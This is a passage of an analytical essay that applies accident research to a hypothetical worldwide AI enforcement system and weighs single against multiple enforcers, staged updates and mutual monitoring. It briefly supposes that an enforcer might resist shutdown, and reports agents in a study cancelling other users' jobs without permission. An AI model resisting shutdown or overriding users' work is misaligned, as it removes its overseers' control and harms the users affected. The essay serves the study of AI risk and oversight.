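Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false engineering belief that people had good reason to hold. Perrow would have to class it as a component failure accident, since one part failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Downer argues that nobody could have foreseen it without testing many aircraft for decades under every combination of conditions. But the official investigators called the airline's maintenance program deficient, although the airline said it had followed the rules.

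Epistemic accidents differ from Perrow's in ways that matter for an enforcer. They are more likely in new kinds of technology, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. They also tend to recur, because every machine built on the same belief has the same weakness. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea, and investigators did not find the cause. Another crashed three months later for the same reason, and investigators then worked out that stress at the corners of the square windows had cracked the metal.

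Because an enforcement system would be new, its designers would have had little chance to correct their beliefs through experience. Suppose they believed that nobody could make a certain virus without ordering DNA, and tested the classifier thoroughly on DNA orders. If somebody found a way to make the virus without an order, those tests would not have revealed the weakness.

Downer adds that engineers learn more from epistemic accidents than from Perrow's kind, because each epistemic accident shows them that a belief was wrong. Airliners are safe partly because engineers have learned from hundreds of crashes. A director of the US Federal Aviation Administration told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft took fifty to seventy years. Engineers could improve an enforcer in the same way, but only if its early mistakes were small.

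### Mistakes made before anyone uses the system

In *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that both schools of accident research concentrate on what happens after an organization starts using a system. He traces several military accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. The contractor first agrees on detailed requirements, then designs and builds the program, and tests it with its users only near the end. By then it is usually too late or too expensive to change the design.

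In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer long enough for the error to matter. In an enforcement system, this failure would be a lapse, and the Patriot shootings of 2003 would be wrongful enforcement. Ding thinks closer contact between programmers and soldiers could have prevented much of the trouble in both wars.

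The *Vincennes* shootdown is harder to classify. The engineer Matt Jaffe had fought for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but with the finished system, the crew had to calculate this from successive altitude readings. They reported that the Iranian airliner was descending toward them when it was climbing. According to one reconstruction, the ship's computer had also changed the airliner's identification number and given the old number to a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who looked up the old number would then have seen data for the Navy plane, which was descending.

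That sounds like one of Perrow's unexpected interactions. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers automatically, and could at least have added an alert. Both descriptions may be true, because the designers had years to find an interaction that the crew could not have worked out in four minutes.

Ding's more hopeful case is the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it with frequent advice from its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that such frequent changes may not suit very high-stakes systems such as nuclear command. An enforcer would be one of these systems, so its makers could follow his advice more freely while designing it than after handing over control.

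### What "inevitable" can mean

When Perrow calls an accident inevitable, he means that nobody can design the possibility out of the system, not that it will happen soon. Even a small risk adds up, however. If the chance of an accident is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance per year | Chance in a century | Chance in a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
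| 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to a dam with a weak wall, so it does not support Perrow's theory in particular. His theory gives a reason to think that *p* is above zero for any complex, tightly coupled system, and that such systems are more prone to system accidents than others, but it does not determine which row of the table a system belongs in.

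The row matters for a worldwide enforcer because much of the benefit in Thorstad's model remains if the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, but not if it is 1 percent. If civilization-ending accidents were the only remaining risk, the enforcer would have to keep their yearly chance near 0.001 percent, and Perrow's theory cannot show that this is impossible.

The table also assumes that the risk never changes. If it started at 0.1 percent a year and fell by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance of an accident ever happening would be just under 10 percent. Perrow accepts that many systems have become simpler or looser with time, and that flying has become much safer. An enforcer might improve too, although new weapons and replacements for its AI could raise the risk again.

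Most system accidents would also fall far short of ending civilization. If an enforcer had one every ten years and one in a thousand was that bad, the yearly risk would be 0.01 percent. Perrow explains why catastrophes are much rarer than accidents using Bhopal, where he puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. After that disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind and a large population nearby without warning. Whether an enforcer's accident became a catastrophe would depend less on such conditions, because the system would already operate wherever people live.

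Perrow found another reason for optimism in the year 2000. Many had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause a worldwide normal accident, but programmers fixed most of the problems beforehand, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. An enforcement system would connect laboratories, networks and police forces that now fail separately, which would remove some of the loose coupling that reassured him.

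## One enforcer or several: what is lost when nothing stands outside

Isolated failures are easier to survive because someone unaffected can help. After an earthquake, rescue teams come from undamaged cities, and hospitals elsewhere take the injured. An outside buffer is anything independent of a failing system that can absorb, limit or repair the damage. The technicians who restored computers after the CrowdStrike failure were an outside buffer because they had machines that did not run the faulty program.

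Whole societies have had such buffers too. Earlier collapses stayed contained, according to a Stanford University article (2026) on Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse. A crisis in North America would not have reached Europe then, but today it might. Connection can also help. Globally linked societies can either support a neighbor in crisis or all collapse together, according to a Utah State University article on Joseph Tainter, another scholar of collapse.

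Bostrom's paper on the singleton lists several processes that limit the damage when a single state goes wrong. Rivals may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology from elsewhere may filter in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform. He says these would not operate in a bad singleton, which would have no other states around it. Bostrom was thinking of stagnation and ruinous economic policies, which last for years, while an accident may do its harm in hours. But most of these processes have counterparts in an accident. People flee the area, neighbors send equipment, and engineers copy a design that still works.

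Bostrom also replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies and regional diversity within itself. That would help with some accidents. In the hypothetical epidemic, the enforcer locked forty hospital laboratories because the DNA they had ordered fitted together into a virus. If one region had kept an older way of testing patients that needed no ordered DNA, its hospitals could have kept working and sent test kits to the others.

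However, societies that differ in every other way would still share the enforcer. If a bad update disabled the classifying AI, they would all lose its protection at once. The enforcer or its designers would also choose which differences to keep, and they might remove the ones that mattered most. For example, a region with its own police drones would be a useful buffer but look like a threat.

### What is left after each kind of failure

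Suppose the classifying AI stops working everywhere for a month. Before the enforcer existed, DNA suppliers employed people to check orders, and police forces had specialists in biological weapons. After twenty quiet years, most of those people have retired and nobody has replaced them.

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim describes the same process in farming. A dairy farm that once kept its records on paper may be unable to feed its cows if its inventory software goes down. Companies throw out old equipment, and the workers who knew the old methods leave. Even old software can be hard to bring back, since it may not run on new machines. Manheim adds that rare failures can make matters worse, because if a flaw stays hidden for years, the owners may be four or five steps beyond the last safe version when it appears, and unable to return to it soon enough. So the longer an enforcer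 worked well, the less there might be to fall back on when it failed.

Outsiders may still be able to help after wrongful enforcement, but the enforcer may mistake them for attackers, just as it might mistake its own engineers. In the epidemic, a university might lend equipment to the locked hospitals, and a network company might restore their connections. The deciding AI has concluded that there are forty conspirators, so it classifies the helpers as accomplices and locks the university too. If each locked institution attracts more than one helper on average, and the system locks the helpers as well, *R* is above 1 and the attempted repair causes a cascade of further locks.

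If there were several enforcers and each could act only in its own region, a university across the border could help without being locked, though its equipment might still be stopped on arrival.

### Ten enforcers compared with one

Suppose the world has ten regions with equal populations, each with its own enforcer. Each enforcer has a 1 percent chance per year of a lapse, and the lapses are independent. The chance of a lapse somewhere is then

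*1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%*

Suppose ten enforcers each have a 1 percent chance per year of a lapse, independently of one another. The chance that all ten lapse in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If a single worldwide enforcer has the same 1 percent chance, the chance of a lapse everywhere is also 1 percent per year, because any lapse leaves the whole world unguarded.

Both arrangements leave an average of a tenth of a region unguarded per year. Ten enforcers nearly always lapse one at a time, whereas a single enforcer's lapse leaves all ten regions unguarded at once. If the damage stays inside the region, separate lapses are better because the other nine regions can help the one that was hit. Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilization if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or halves the world economy for more than a decade. Even a lapse that killed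 everyone in one region would kill only 10 percent. At least two regions would have to lapse in the same year to reach 15 percent, and the chance of that is 0.43 percent, less than half the risk with a single enforcer.

If a lapse in any one region lets the whole world be destroyed, a single enforcer is almost ten times safer than ten. Most threats fall between this case and one where the damage stays in its own region. Let *f* be the share of regional lapses whose damage spreads and destroys the other regions too. The yearly chance of a worldwide disaster is roughly 10 × 1% × *f* with ten enforcers and 1% with one, so ten are safer when *f* is below about a tenth.

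These figures apply mainly to lapses caused by breakdowns, such as a bad update, because ten separate systems have ten chances to break down. If lapses usually came from overlooked plots instead, each of ten equally accurate regional enforcers would face a tenth of the plots and overlook a tenth as many. Each would have a 0.1 percent chance of a lapse per year, so the chance of a lapse somewhere would be about 1 percent, the same as for a single enforcer. The single enforcer would also look better than these figures suggest, because overlooking a plot would not leave the rest of the world unguarded.

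Regions would also differ in how well they enforced the rules. If nine regions each had a 1 percent chance of a lapse and the tenth had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one lapse would rise to 17.8 percent. Plotters who knew about the weak region would move there.

The case for several enforcers is clearer when the failure is wrongful enforcement. A virus crosses borders by itself, but a regional enforcer cannot lock a laboratory abroad if it has no drones or network controls there. Its mistakes can still hurt other regions, for example by closing a factory that makes their medicines, but most of the direct damage stays in its own region.

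### Threats for which one gap is enough

Bostrom's argument for global governance is strongest when *f* is close to 1. He imagines a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could cause a pandemic that kills billions. He says it would then be unacceptable for any state to lack the means to prevent misuse almost perfectly, even for a respectable reason such as a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, except that the danger to others would be far greater.

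If each of the 193 United Nations member states ran its own enforcer, and each enforcer had an independent 1 percent chance of a lapse per year, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be 86 percent. In a footnote about scientists who might publish a dangerous secret, Bostrom says that when many people can each take some action independently, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. This applies even if they have the same goals but judge the evidence differently. Enforcers that could each use force anywhere would have the same problem, because the one most inclined to see a plot would decide for everybody.

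Bostrom's homemade atomic bomb suits regional enforcers better than the virus does. One bomb destroys a city, and a regional lapse might lead to the loss of many, but the explosions do not spread to other continents as a virus does. The bomb leaves an enforcer only hours to act. A virus made from ordered DNA requires almost complete coverage of the world, but in the earlier example it left 57 days to check an alarm, which is enough time for separate enforcers to consult one another. The hardest case would be a weapon that anyone could make in an afternoon and that then spread everywhere.

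*f* also depends on other defenses. If regions could quickly close their borders and make vaccines, fewer lapses would turn into worldwide disasters, and having several enforcers would become safer compared with having one.

### The fragile world hypothesis and fragmented power

Manheim's paper replies to Bostrom's warning about a "black ball", a single invention that destroys civilization. Manheim proposes that beneficial inventions and those with mixed effects, Bostrom's white and gray balls, could also destroy it as they accumulate. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

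For this to happen, three things would have to be true. People must come to depend on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones. Failures must be rare enough for these systems to grow far beyond what anyone can maintain or replace. And the failures must either trigger one another or have a single cause, which may be hidden. Manheim gives the example of carmakers who discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. He also cites a study that found that 12 to 13 percent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

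A worldwide enforcer could easily meet all three conditions. Its predecessors would decline, a record with few incidents would encourage governments to rely on it more, and every region would depend on the same system. Manheim contrasts technology, where the backup is usually almost identical to the original, with ecosystems, where many different species can do the same job. If a disease kills one species of pollinator, others can still pollinate the flowers.

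He says the hypothesis would fail if new technology favored robustness over efficiency in every critical field, if resources became so abundant that robustness required little sacrifice, or if engineers could easily find weak points in advance. Very capable AI might help bring about any of these conditions. His conclusions give only mixed support to having several enforcers. He says that effective global governance would plausibly reduce the danger, but that preventive policing would not, since a collapse can happen without anyone intending it.

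His reason is economic. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so it spends too little on preventing failures that would also ruin others. Regional enforcers would have the same incentive. If one of them missed a virus that then killed people evenly across the world, about nine-tenths of the victims would live in other regions, and the government of the enforcer's own region might not spend enough to protect them. A central authority could make every region pay its share. Manheim's argument therefore supports having different systems and an authority that can require each one to be good enough.

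The broader case for fragmented power is that a civilization can survive losing any one part if no part is large enough to destroy the rest when it fails. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* applies this case to weapons and describes two traps. In "small kills all", cheap technology lets a few people destroy everyone, as Bostrom fears. In "civilization suicide", a world government strong enough to prevent that becomes a single point of failure, and a mistake that destroys it destroys everyone. The chapter credits this warning to the economist Robin Hanson. When there are several powers and one destroys itself, the others can take over its place and resources.

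The chapter proposes a set of protective systems that monitor one another as a remedy, but concedes that the transition would be dangerous. A country that expected a rival to deploy such a system first might attack to prevent it, and the chapter offers no simple solution to this. It also acknowledges that a balance of power can fail after a long time, as the European order that followed the Peace of Westphalia did.

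An accident could also upset the balance. If one region's enforcer mistakenly sent drones across a border, the enforcer on the other side might treat them as an attack and respond. A single enforcer would have no counterpart to fight, but ten enforcers form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.02 percent chance per year of starting a war by accident, the total chance would be about 0.9 percent per year, nearly as high as the 1 percent chance that a single enforcer lapses. If such wars were as destructive as a worldwide lapse, they would cancel most of the benefit of having ten enforcers.

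Several enforcers might also not stay separate. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is. He notes that existing surveillance organizations often have no effective competition and rarely delegate work to people with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious room for improvement. But if ten regional enforcers all bought their data from the same company, they would be much less independent than they appeared.

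### Overlapping enforcers

Dividing the world into regions leaves only one guard in each place. Another possibility is to have three enforcers that each watch the whole world, and to use force only when two of them agree. A lapse then requires at least two to fail at once. If each has an independent 1 percent chance per year, the chance of that is

*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%*

As with three classifiers that vote, this also makes wrongful enforcement less likely.

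The rule for how enforcers reach a decision matters as much as their number. If all three had to agree, wrongful enforcement would be extremely unlikely, but any one of them could cause a lapse, and the chance of a lapse would be 3 percent. A single veto can be valuable when the alarm is false, though it would also let a real plotter through. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Foresight Institute's chapter, Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to fire nuclear weapons at American ships that the captain wrongly thought were attacking.

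The political scientist Martin Landau made a similar case for overlapping government agencies in the 1960s. He relied on von Neumann's work on redundancy in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022). The last column of the table uses the beta-factor model described earlier and assumes that a tenth of each enforcer's lapses have a cause that disables all the enforcers.

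| Arrangement | Lapse somewhere, independent | Lapse everywhere, independent | Lapse everywhere, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide enforcer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten regional enforcers | 9.6% | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| Three worldwide enforcers, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

When the three overlapping enforcers share causes of failure, they lapse four times as often as they would if they were independent, but only about an eighth as often as a single enforcer. Even if they were independent, the chance of a lapse would be 2.9 percent per century. If every lapse ended civilization, that would be too high to preserve most of the benefit in Thorstad's model.

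Like guards and reviewers, enforcers might also become less careful because they had partners. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, a growing team stays as reliable as before only if a small drop in care already saves each member much of the effort of being careful. If the three enforcers' governments relaxed until each enforcer had a 5.9 percent chance of a lapse, the chance of two lapsing together would be back to 1 percent, and three enforcers would be no safer than one.

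Copies of one AI would make especially poor partners. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which identical agents had nine jobs to send to two places, one with room for six and the other for two. In all 24 runs in which the agents shared a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so six jobs got done and the smaller place stayed empty. Three copies of an enforcer might similarly all watch the same suspect after receiving the same intelligence report.

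*Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on research by Anthropic, likewise describes agents so alike that if one would do something harmful in a given situation, the rest generally would too. According to the commentary, the problem should be smaller in practice, because different organizations will probably use different models and give them different information. Overlapping enforcers would need to differ in both their models and their information.

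### What happens when AI agents divide the work

Enforcers that differed enough to catch one another's mistakes would also have to coordinate, and current AI agents often coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge their code, patients booking at a full clinic, and friends placing a joint order or reservation. The users wanted different things, and there was never enough for everyone. In every setting, the teams served the group worse than the single agent did, even when the agents could message one another.

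With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single Opus 5 agent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so it was not simply harmful.

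The clinic is closest to an enforcer's work because the agents had to recognize an emergency from scattered clues. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents handled 93 percent of cases successfully, and a single agent handled 97 percent. When the same kind of information arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57 percent and the single agent's to 93 percent. A plotter who ordered one piece of DNA in each of several regions would exploit the same weakness.

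Sharing the facts would not always be enough. In 80 percent of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end, but the patient still did not get the appointment. In the joint orders, the agent that completed a purchase had nearly always been sent the other user's request, but often did so before reading it. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed. An enforcer that had to read its partners' warnings before using force might avoid some mistakes, though it would act after a short delay.

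These results apply only partly to enforcement. The agents worked for people with competing wishes, while enforcers would mostly share a goal, although regional ones might compete for inspectors or drones. Nobody in the simulations was trying to deceive the agents. Clear instructions also removed the gap in the clinic. When Opus 5 teams were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before hanging up, they succeeded in 95 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the single agent.

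The study also measured how well each arrangement worked under ordinary conditions. The single agent never had a breakdown that left every user without help, which is the event that several enforcers are supposed to guard against. The results therefore give some idea of how much dividing the work can reduce performance, but not of how much a second, independent enforcer would help if the first one failed.

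## Designs that loosen the system, and what they cost

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve the other dangerous technologies he considered, including chemical plants and airliners. His later article *Accidents, Normal* also allows for redesigning the most dangerous systems so that their parts interact more simply and have more slack.

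Perrow considers who the victims of an accident are as well as how many there are. According to a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, he worries especially about bystanders and future generations, who benefit less from a risky activity than its operators do and know less about the risk. Most victims of an enforcer's accidents would be bystanders, and there could be a huge number of them, so by this standard an enforcer belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons.

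However, Perrow is vague about costs, according to the review. He admits that giving up nuclear power would disrupt the economy, but says this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. A country without nuclear power can get its electricity in other ways, but a world without an enforcer might have no defense against a weapon like Bostrom's homemade atomic bomb. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

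Perrow later argued against concentration in general. According to a Stanford CISAC page on his 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe*, he wanted to make dangerous targets smaller instead of only protecting them. One of his examples is the railroad tank car that carries 90 tons of chlorine through a city. A review in American Scientist objected that spreading out people and infrastructure would move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. Ten small chlorine depots would have ten chances of a leak, though each leak would be smaller.

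In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommends building systems from modules, parts that engineers can test separately and that can fail without bringing down the others. He contrasts two nineteenth-century textile industries. New England had huge integrated mills, which were vulnerable to fires, floods and slumps. Philadelphia had many small firms, and if one failed, its workers moved to another nearby. Being separate protected the small firms from one another's failures, but not from a shared cause. Both industries declined at the end of the century because of foreign competition and cheaper labor in the South.

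Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic about the systems he would abandon, because redundancy is only one of an engineer's tools. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that have no need to affect each other, or shape plugs so that only the right one fits. Each prevents a whole class of accidents without anyone foreseeing them individually. Engineers can also prepare for the aftermath of an accident, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink.

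An enforcement system could use both ideas. An unarmed drone cannot shoot an innocent person, whatever the AI concludes, but it also cannot shoot an armed plotter. Stocks of vaccines and test kits would serve as lifeboats, limiting the harm whether the enforcer overlooked a virus or locked the hospital laboratories testing for one, without weakening enforcement.

According to Dulac and colleagues, simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. This is less clearly true of an enforcer, because speed is part of the goal against the fastest threats. They also say that how much risk to accept is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle.

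### A narrower job

An enforcement system with fewer tasks would have fewer unforeseen interactions. It could police only computer chip factories, for instance, or only companies that make DNA to order. Turchin and colleagues put the number of chip factories in the world at around 200 in 2019, each costing billions of dollars. Inspectors could monitor that many factories without requiring everyone to wear a camera.

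Suppose a general enforcer has 100 rules, 20 for each of five kinds of threat. Any two rules might conflict, so there are 4,950 pairs to check. Five separate enforcers with 20 rules each have 950 pairs in total, and the number of triples falls from 161,700 to 5,700. The enforcers have to be separate in practice, since they could still affect one another if they shared a data center or a fleet of drones.

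Limiting the enforcer's powers would help too. In the hypothetical epidemic, the system cut off forty laboratories and then treated their silence as evidence of guilt. An enforcer that could only refuse DNA orders could not have made this mistake. The hospitals would have had trouble developing their tests, but would have kept their equipment and network connections and could have complained.

A narrow enforcer can't stop threats that don't pass through its bottleneck, and Bostrom's bomb has no bottleneck because it is made of everyday materials. Turchin and colleagues think enough computers may already exist to build a dangerous AI, so a chip enforcer might come too late. A plotter who combined methods, for example by hacking a DNA supplier's order log, might also look harmless to each narrow enforcer.

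### Staged updates and a held-back group

Designers could send each update to a few machines first and also keep a tenth of the classifiers a month behind the rest. The faulty code in Google's 2025 outage went unnoticed for two weeks, so machines running month-old code would have kept working. CrowdStrike's fault went unnoticed for about five months, so machines a month behind would have avoided that outage only if they had also received the new detection rules late.

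If all the other classifiers failed, the held-back tenth would face ten times its normal load. It might fail as well, unless it handled only the most dangerous cases.

Held-back classifiers also could not recognize a newly discovered weapon until they received the update. A plotter who chose a DNA supplier at random would have a one in ten chance of getting one with an out-of-date classifier, but a plotter who knew which suppliers had them could choose one of those. Engineers could avoid this by running an old classifier in reserve beside each new one and using it only if the new one failed. This would take more computing but would barely weaken enforcement.

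### A delay before irreversible acts

Delays loosen the coupling directly. The enforcer could put a suspicious DNA order on hold at once, because a person can release it later, but wait three days before destroying samples or using force. If inquiries cleared up half of the remaining false alarms each day, they would clear up seven-eighths of them in three days. A fourth day would clear up only another sixteenth, so making the delay much longer would gain little.

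A three-day delay does almost no harm when there are 57 days to spare, as in the earlier DNA example, but the attack on the power grid left only 17 minutes. A fixed delay prevents the enforcer from stopping any threat that leaves less time than the delay, and plotters who learned the rule would look for such threats. Designers could set a different delay for each kind of threat, but the enforcer would then have to identify the threat correctly. Separate delays would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's computer had mistaken it for a missile that required an immediate response.

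It is also hard to say which acts are irreversible. An official can reopen a locked laboratory, but a patient may have died while it was closed.

### A limit on simultaneous interventions

In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that these algorithms did not use AI. An enforcer's interventions might trigger one another in a similar way, and capping the number of interventions would limit the damage whatever the cause.

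Suppose the enforcer normally intervenes 22 times a day, once for each real plot in the earlier example, and a person must approve any intervention after the fiftieth. If the plots are independent, chance alone would push the number above 50 only about once in 30,000 years. When the enforcer reaches the cap, something unusual has almost certainly happened, either in the enforcer or in the world. A faulty update that flagged 80 million people could cause at most 50 wrongful interventions that day before a person had to approve any more.

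This cap of 50 would not have saved the forty hospital laboratories, so designers would also need lower caps for each region and each kind of institution, such as three hospital laboratories at a time.

A cap weakens the defense against many simultaneous attacks. If a group launched 300 plots on the same day, 250 would have to wait for a person's approval. A group might also use up the cap with 50 harmless decoys before carrying out one real attack.

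### People who can still do the work

People can take over from an AI that breaks down only if they have kept their skills. Chin and colleagues describe experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. The people who had lost the assistant then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had it. Companies can lose skills too. The payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, and cut back on hiring. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring again.

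Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a plan for doing the work without it. For an enforcer, people would need to practice that plan regularly, perhaps by running the whole system one day a month. If they caught 90 percent of plots, they would miss about two of the 22 that day.

Staff could practice more safely in parallel with the AI, by judging a sample of cases without seeing its answers. Engineers could then compare the results. If the system screened a million DNA orders a day, a staff of about a hundred could check 1 percent of them at five minutes each. This would cost money but would not reduce enforcement, and it might reveal near misses that nobody would otherwise notice.

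However, a hundred people could not take over from the AI. Checking every order would require about 10,000 people, and even they could not respond to an attack that left only minutes to act. A manual fallback would therefore preserve some slow enforcement during a breakdown but very little of the fastest kind.

### An expiry date

Goertzel's AI Nanny would hand over control within 200 years. If the chance of a disastrous accident were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one would be 18 percent over 200 years and 5 percent over 50. An earlier expiry date would also give people less time to forget how they managed without the enforcer, and would make governments decide whether it was still worth its risks.

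A temporary enforcer's protection would end when the enforcer was shut down. Since the risk has to stay low long after the time of perils, such an enforcer is useful mainly for keeping people safe until something better is available, such as vaccines that people can make within days. If nothing better existed by the expiry date, governments would probably renew the enforcer, and after several renewals the date might no longer be a real limit. Even an enforcer with the right goals might resist shutdown if it expected a catastrophe afterward.

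Individual rules could expire much sooner. Suppose each of the 100 rules expired after two years unless an engineer justified it again, and half expired. The remaining 50 would form 1,225 pairs instead of 4,950, although some of the expired rules might have stopped a plot.

### Watchers that act against one another

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) propose a decentralized network of automatic watchers that would reveal nothing to people unless an observation met criteria set in advance. The network is meant to prevent weapons that future technology could build molecule by molecule in a small laboratory. Preventing these would require monitoring almost everywhere, and Peterson and colleagues expect that a central authority would abuse that monitoring.

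The watchers would also monitor one another and take "immediate physical action against malfunctioning watchers". Together they would have an effective monopoly on force. Anyone could inspect the design, and the countries involved would deploy the network at the same time, so that none had to trust another to go first.

Peterson and colleagues use the US Constitution as one of their models. The framers set the branches of government against one another mainly to avoid tyranny. Peterson and colleagues accept that checks and balances make a system slower, and think the extra safety is worth it. But courts and legislatures usually take weeks or months to check a president, which gives people time to find out what is happening. Watchers that acted immediately would divide power without allowing that time.

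The network would be looser than a single enforcer in one respect, because no central fault could misdirect all the watchers, and working watchers could stop a broken one. But the power to disable a neighbor also gives faults a new way to spread. Suppose a watcher disables a broken neighbor while 20 others observe it. Each observer has a 4 percent chance of mistaking this for a malfunction and attacking the watcher that acted, and 20 more observe each of these attacks. *R*, the average number of further attacks that each act of force causes, is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and each broken watcher leads to an average of five acts of force. If the chance of a mistake rises to 5 percent, *R* reaches 1, and disabling one broken watcher could start a fight across the whole network.

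If two observers had to agree before either responded, as in the two-of-three rule for enforcers, the chance of a mistaken response would be about 19 percent and the average would fall to about 1.2 acts of force. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which is more plausible if the observers run different models. They would also need time to confer, so they could no longer act immediately. Fewer observers would also reduce *R*, but a broken watcher would be more likely to go unnoticed.

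Mutual watching might also clash with staged updates. If a tenth of the watchers received an update first and began to behave differently, the rest might flag them as malfunctioning. Two safeguards that are each sensible alone could together start the kind of accident they are meant to prevent.

Peterson and colleagues put much of their trust in software with a mathematical proof of security, which would hold however intelligent the attacker was. They acknowledge that such proofs assume the hardware works as described. But proving that nobody can break into a watcher does not prove that it can tell a malfunction from a repair. In one of their own examples, hackers in 2016 exploited a bug in a program called The DAO to take cryptocurrency worth $60 million, although Ethereum, the platform it ran on, worked as designed. Ethereum's community then changed the platform's software to undo the theft.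 Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent because people overrode the rules. For preventing accidents, however, the ability to override them is reassuring. Watchers with a monopoly on force might have treated the override as a malfunction and stopped it.

Turchin and colleagues discuss a related idea, a "net of AIs" in which many superhuman AIs with different goals keep one another in check. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue AI and could restrain it much as an immune system restrains a cancerous cell, though immune systems also sometimes attack healthy tissue. The AIs would negotiate constantly and need a peaceful way to settle conflicts. The negotiation could provide the slack that Peterson's watchers lack, because an AI that saw another behaving oddly could ask for an explanation before acting.

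Different goals would also give the AIs more reasons to fight. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether the net would be stable, break down into war or end with one AI in charge. They recognize that a dangerous AI could act locally, for example by making a virus, and kill everyone quickly, though they think the other AIs could probably prevent it. Varying the goals mainly protects against giving an AI the wrong goal, and would do less to prevent accidents in a system whose goals are right.

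Mutual enforcement would loosen the coupling more reliably if the watchers had only weak powers over one another. If a watcher could suspend a neighbor for an hour but not destroy it, a mistake would interrupt coverage in one place for an hour, and people would have some time to intervene before the suspensions spread.

### Larger buffers for larger banks

Regulators already impose stricter rules on banks whose failure would spread further. After the 2008 financial crisis, two international bodies, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, set special rules for banks whose collapse could destabilize the world's financial system. Chin and colleagues explain that regulators sort these banks into five groups by importance and require larger capital buffers in the higher groups. (Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.) Regulators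 keep the top group empty to deter any bank from growing large enough to enter it.

Chin and colleagues conclude that an AI company's obligations might similarly grow with its importance to society, and that governments might help new competitors. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to language models in 2025, and warn that this concentration makes shared mistakes more likely. They do not say what an AI company's equivalent of capital would be.

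For an enforcer, the equivalent of bank capital might be trained staff, spare equipment and medical supplies that work without the enforcer. A worldwide enforcer would need more of these than a regional one, and would belong in the group that bank regulators keep empty. Capital can absorb a loss from any cause, but a store of test kits helps only in an epidemic, so an enforcer would need many kinds of reserve.

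Capital offers only limited protection, even to banks. In 2023 Credit Suisse, one of the specially regulated banks, met its capital requirements but lost its customers' confidence, and the Swiss government arranged for a rival to buy it. Governments can also remove protections after a long quiet period. Perrow writes that American law had separated ordinary banking from riskier investment banking since the 1930s, but that from 1999 one firm could do both. He thinks growing concentration magnified the risks before the 2008 crisis, though he notes that people still debate what caused the crisis.

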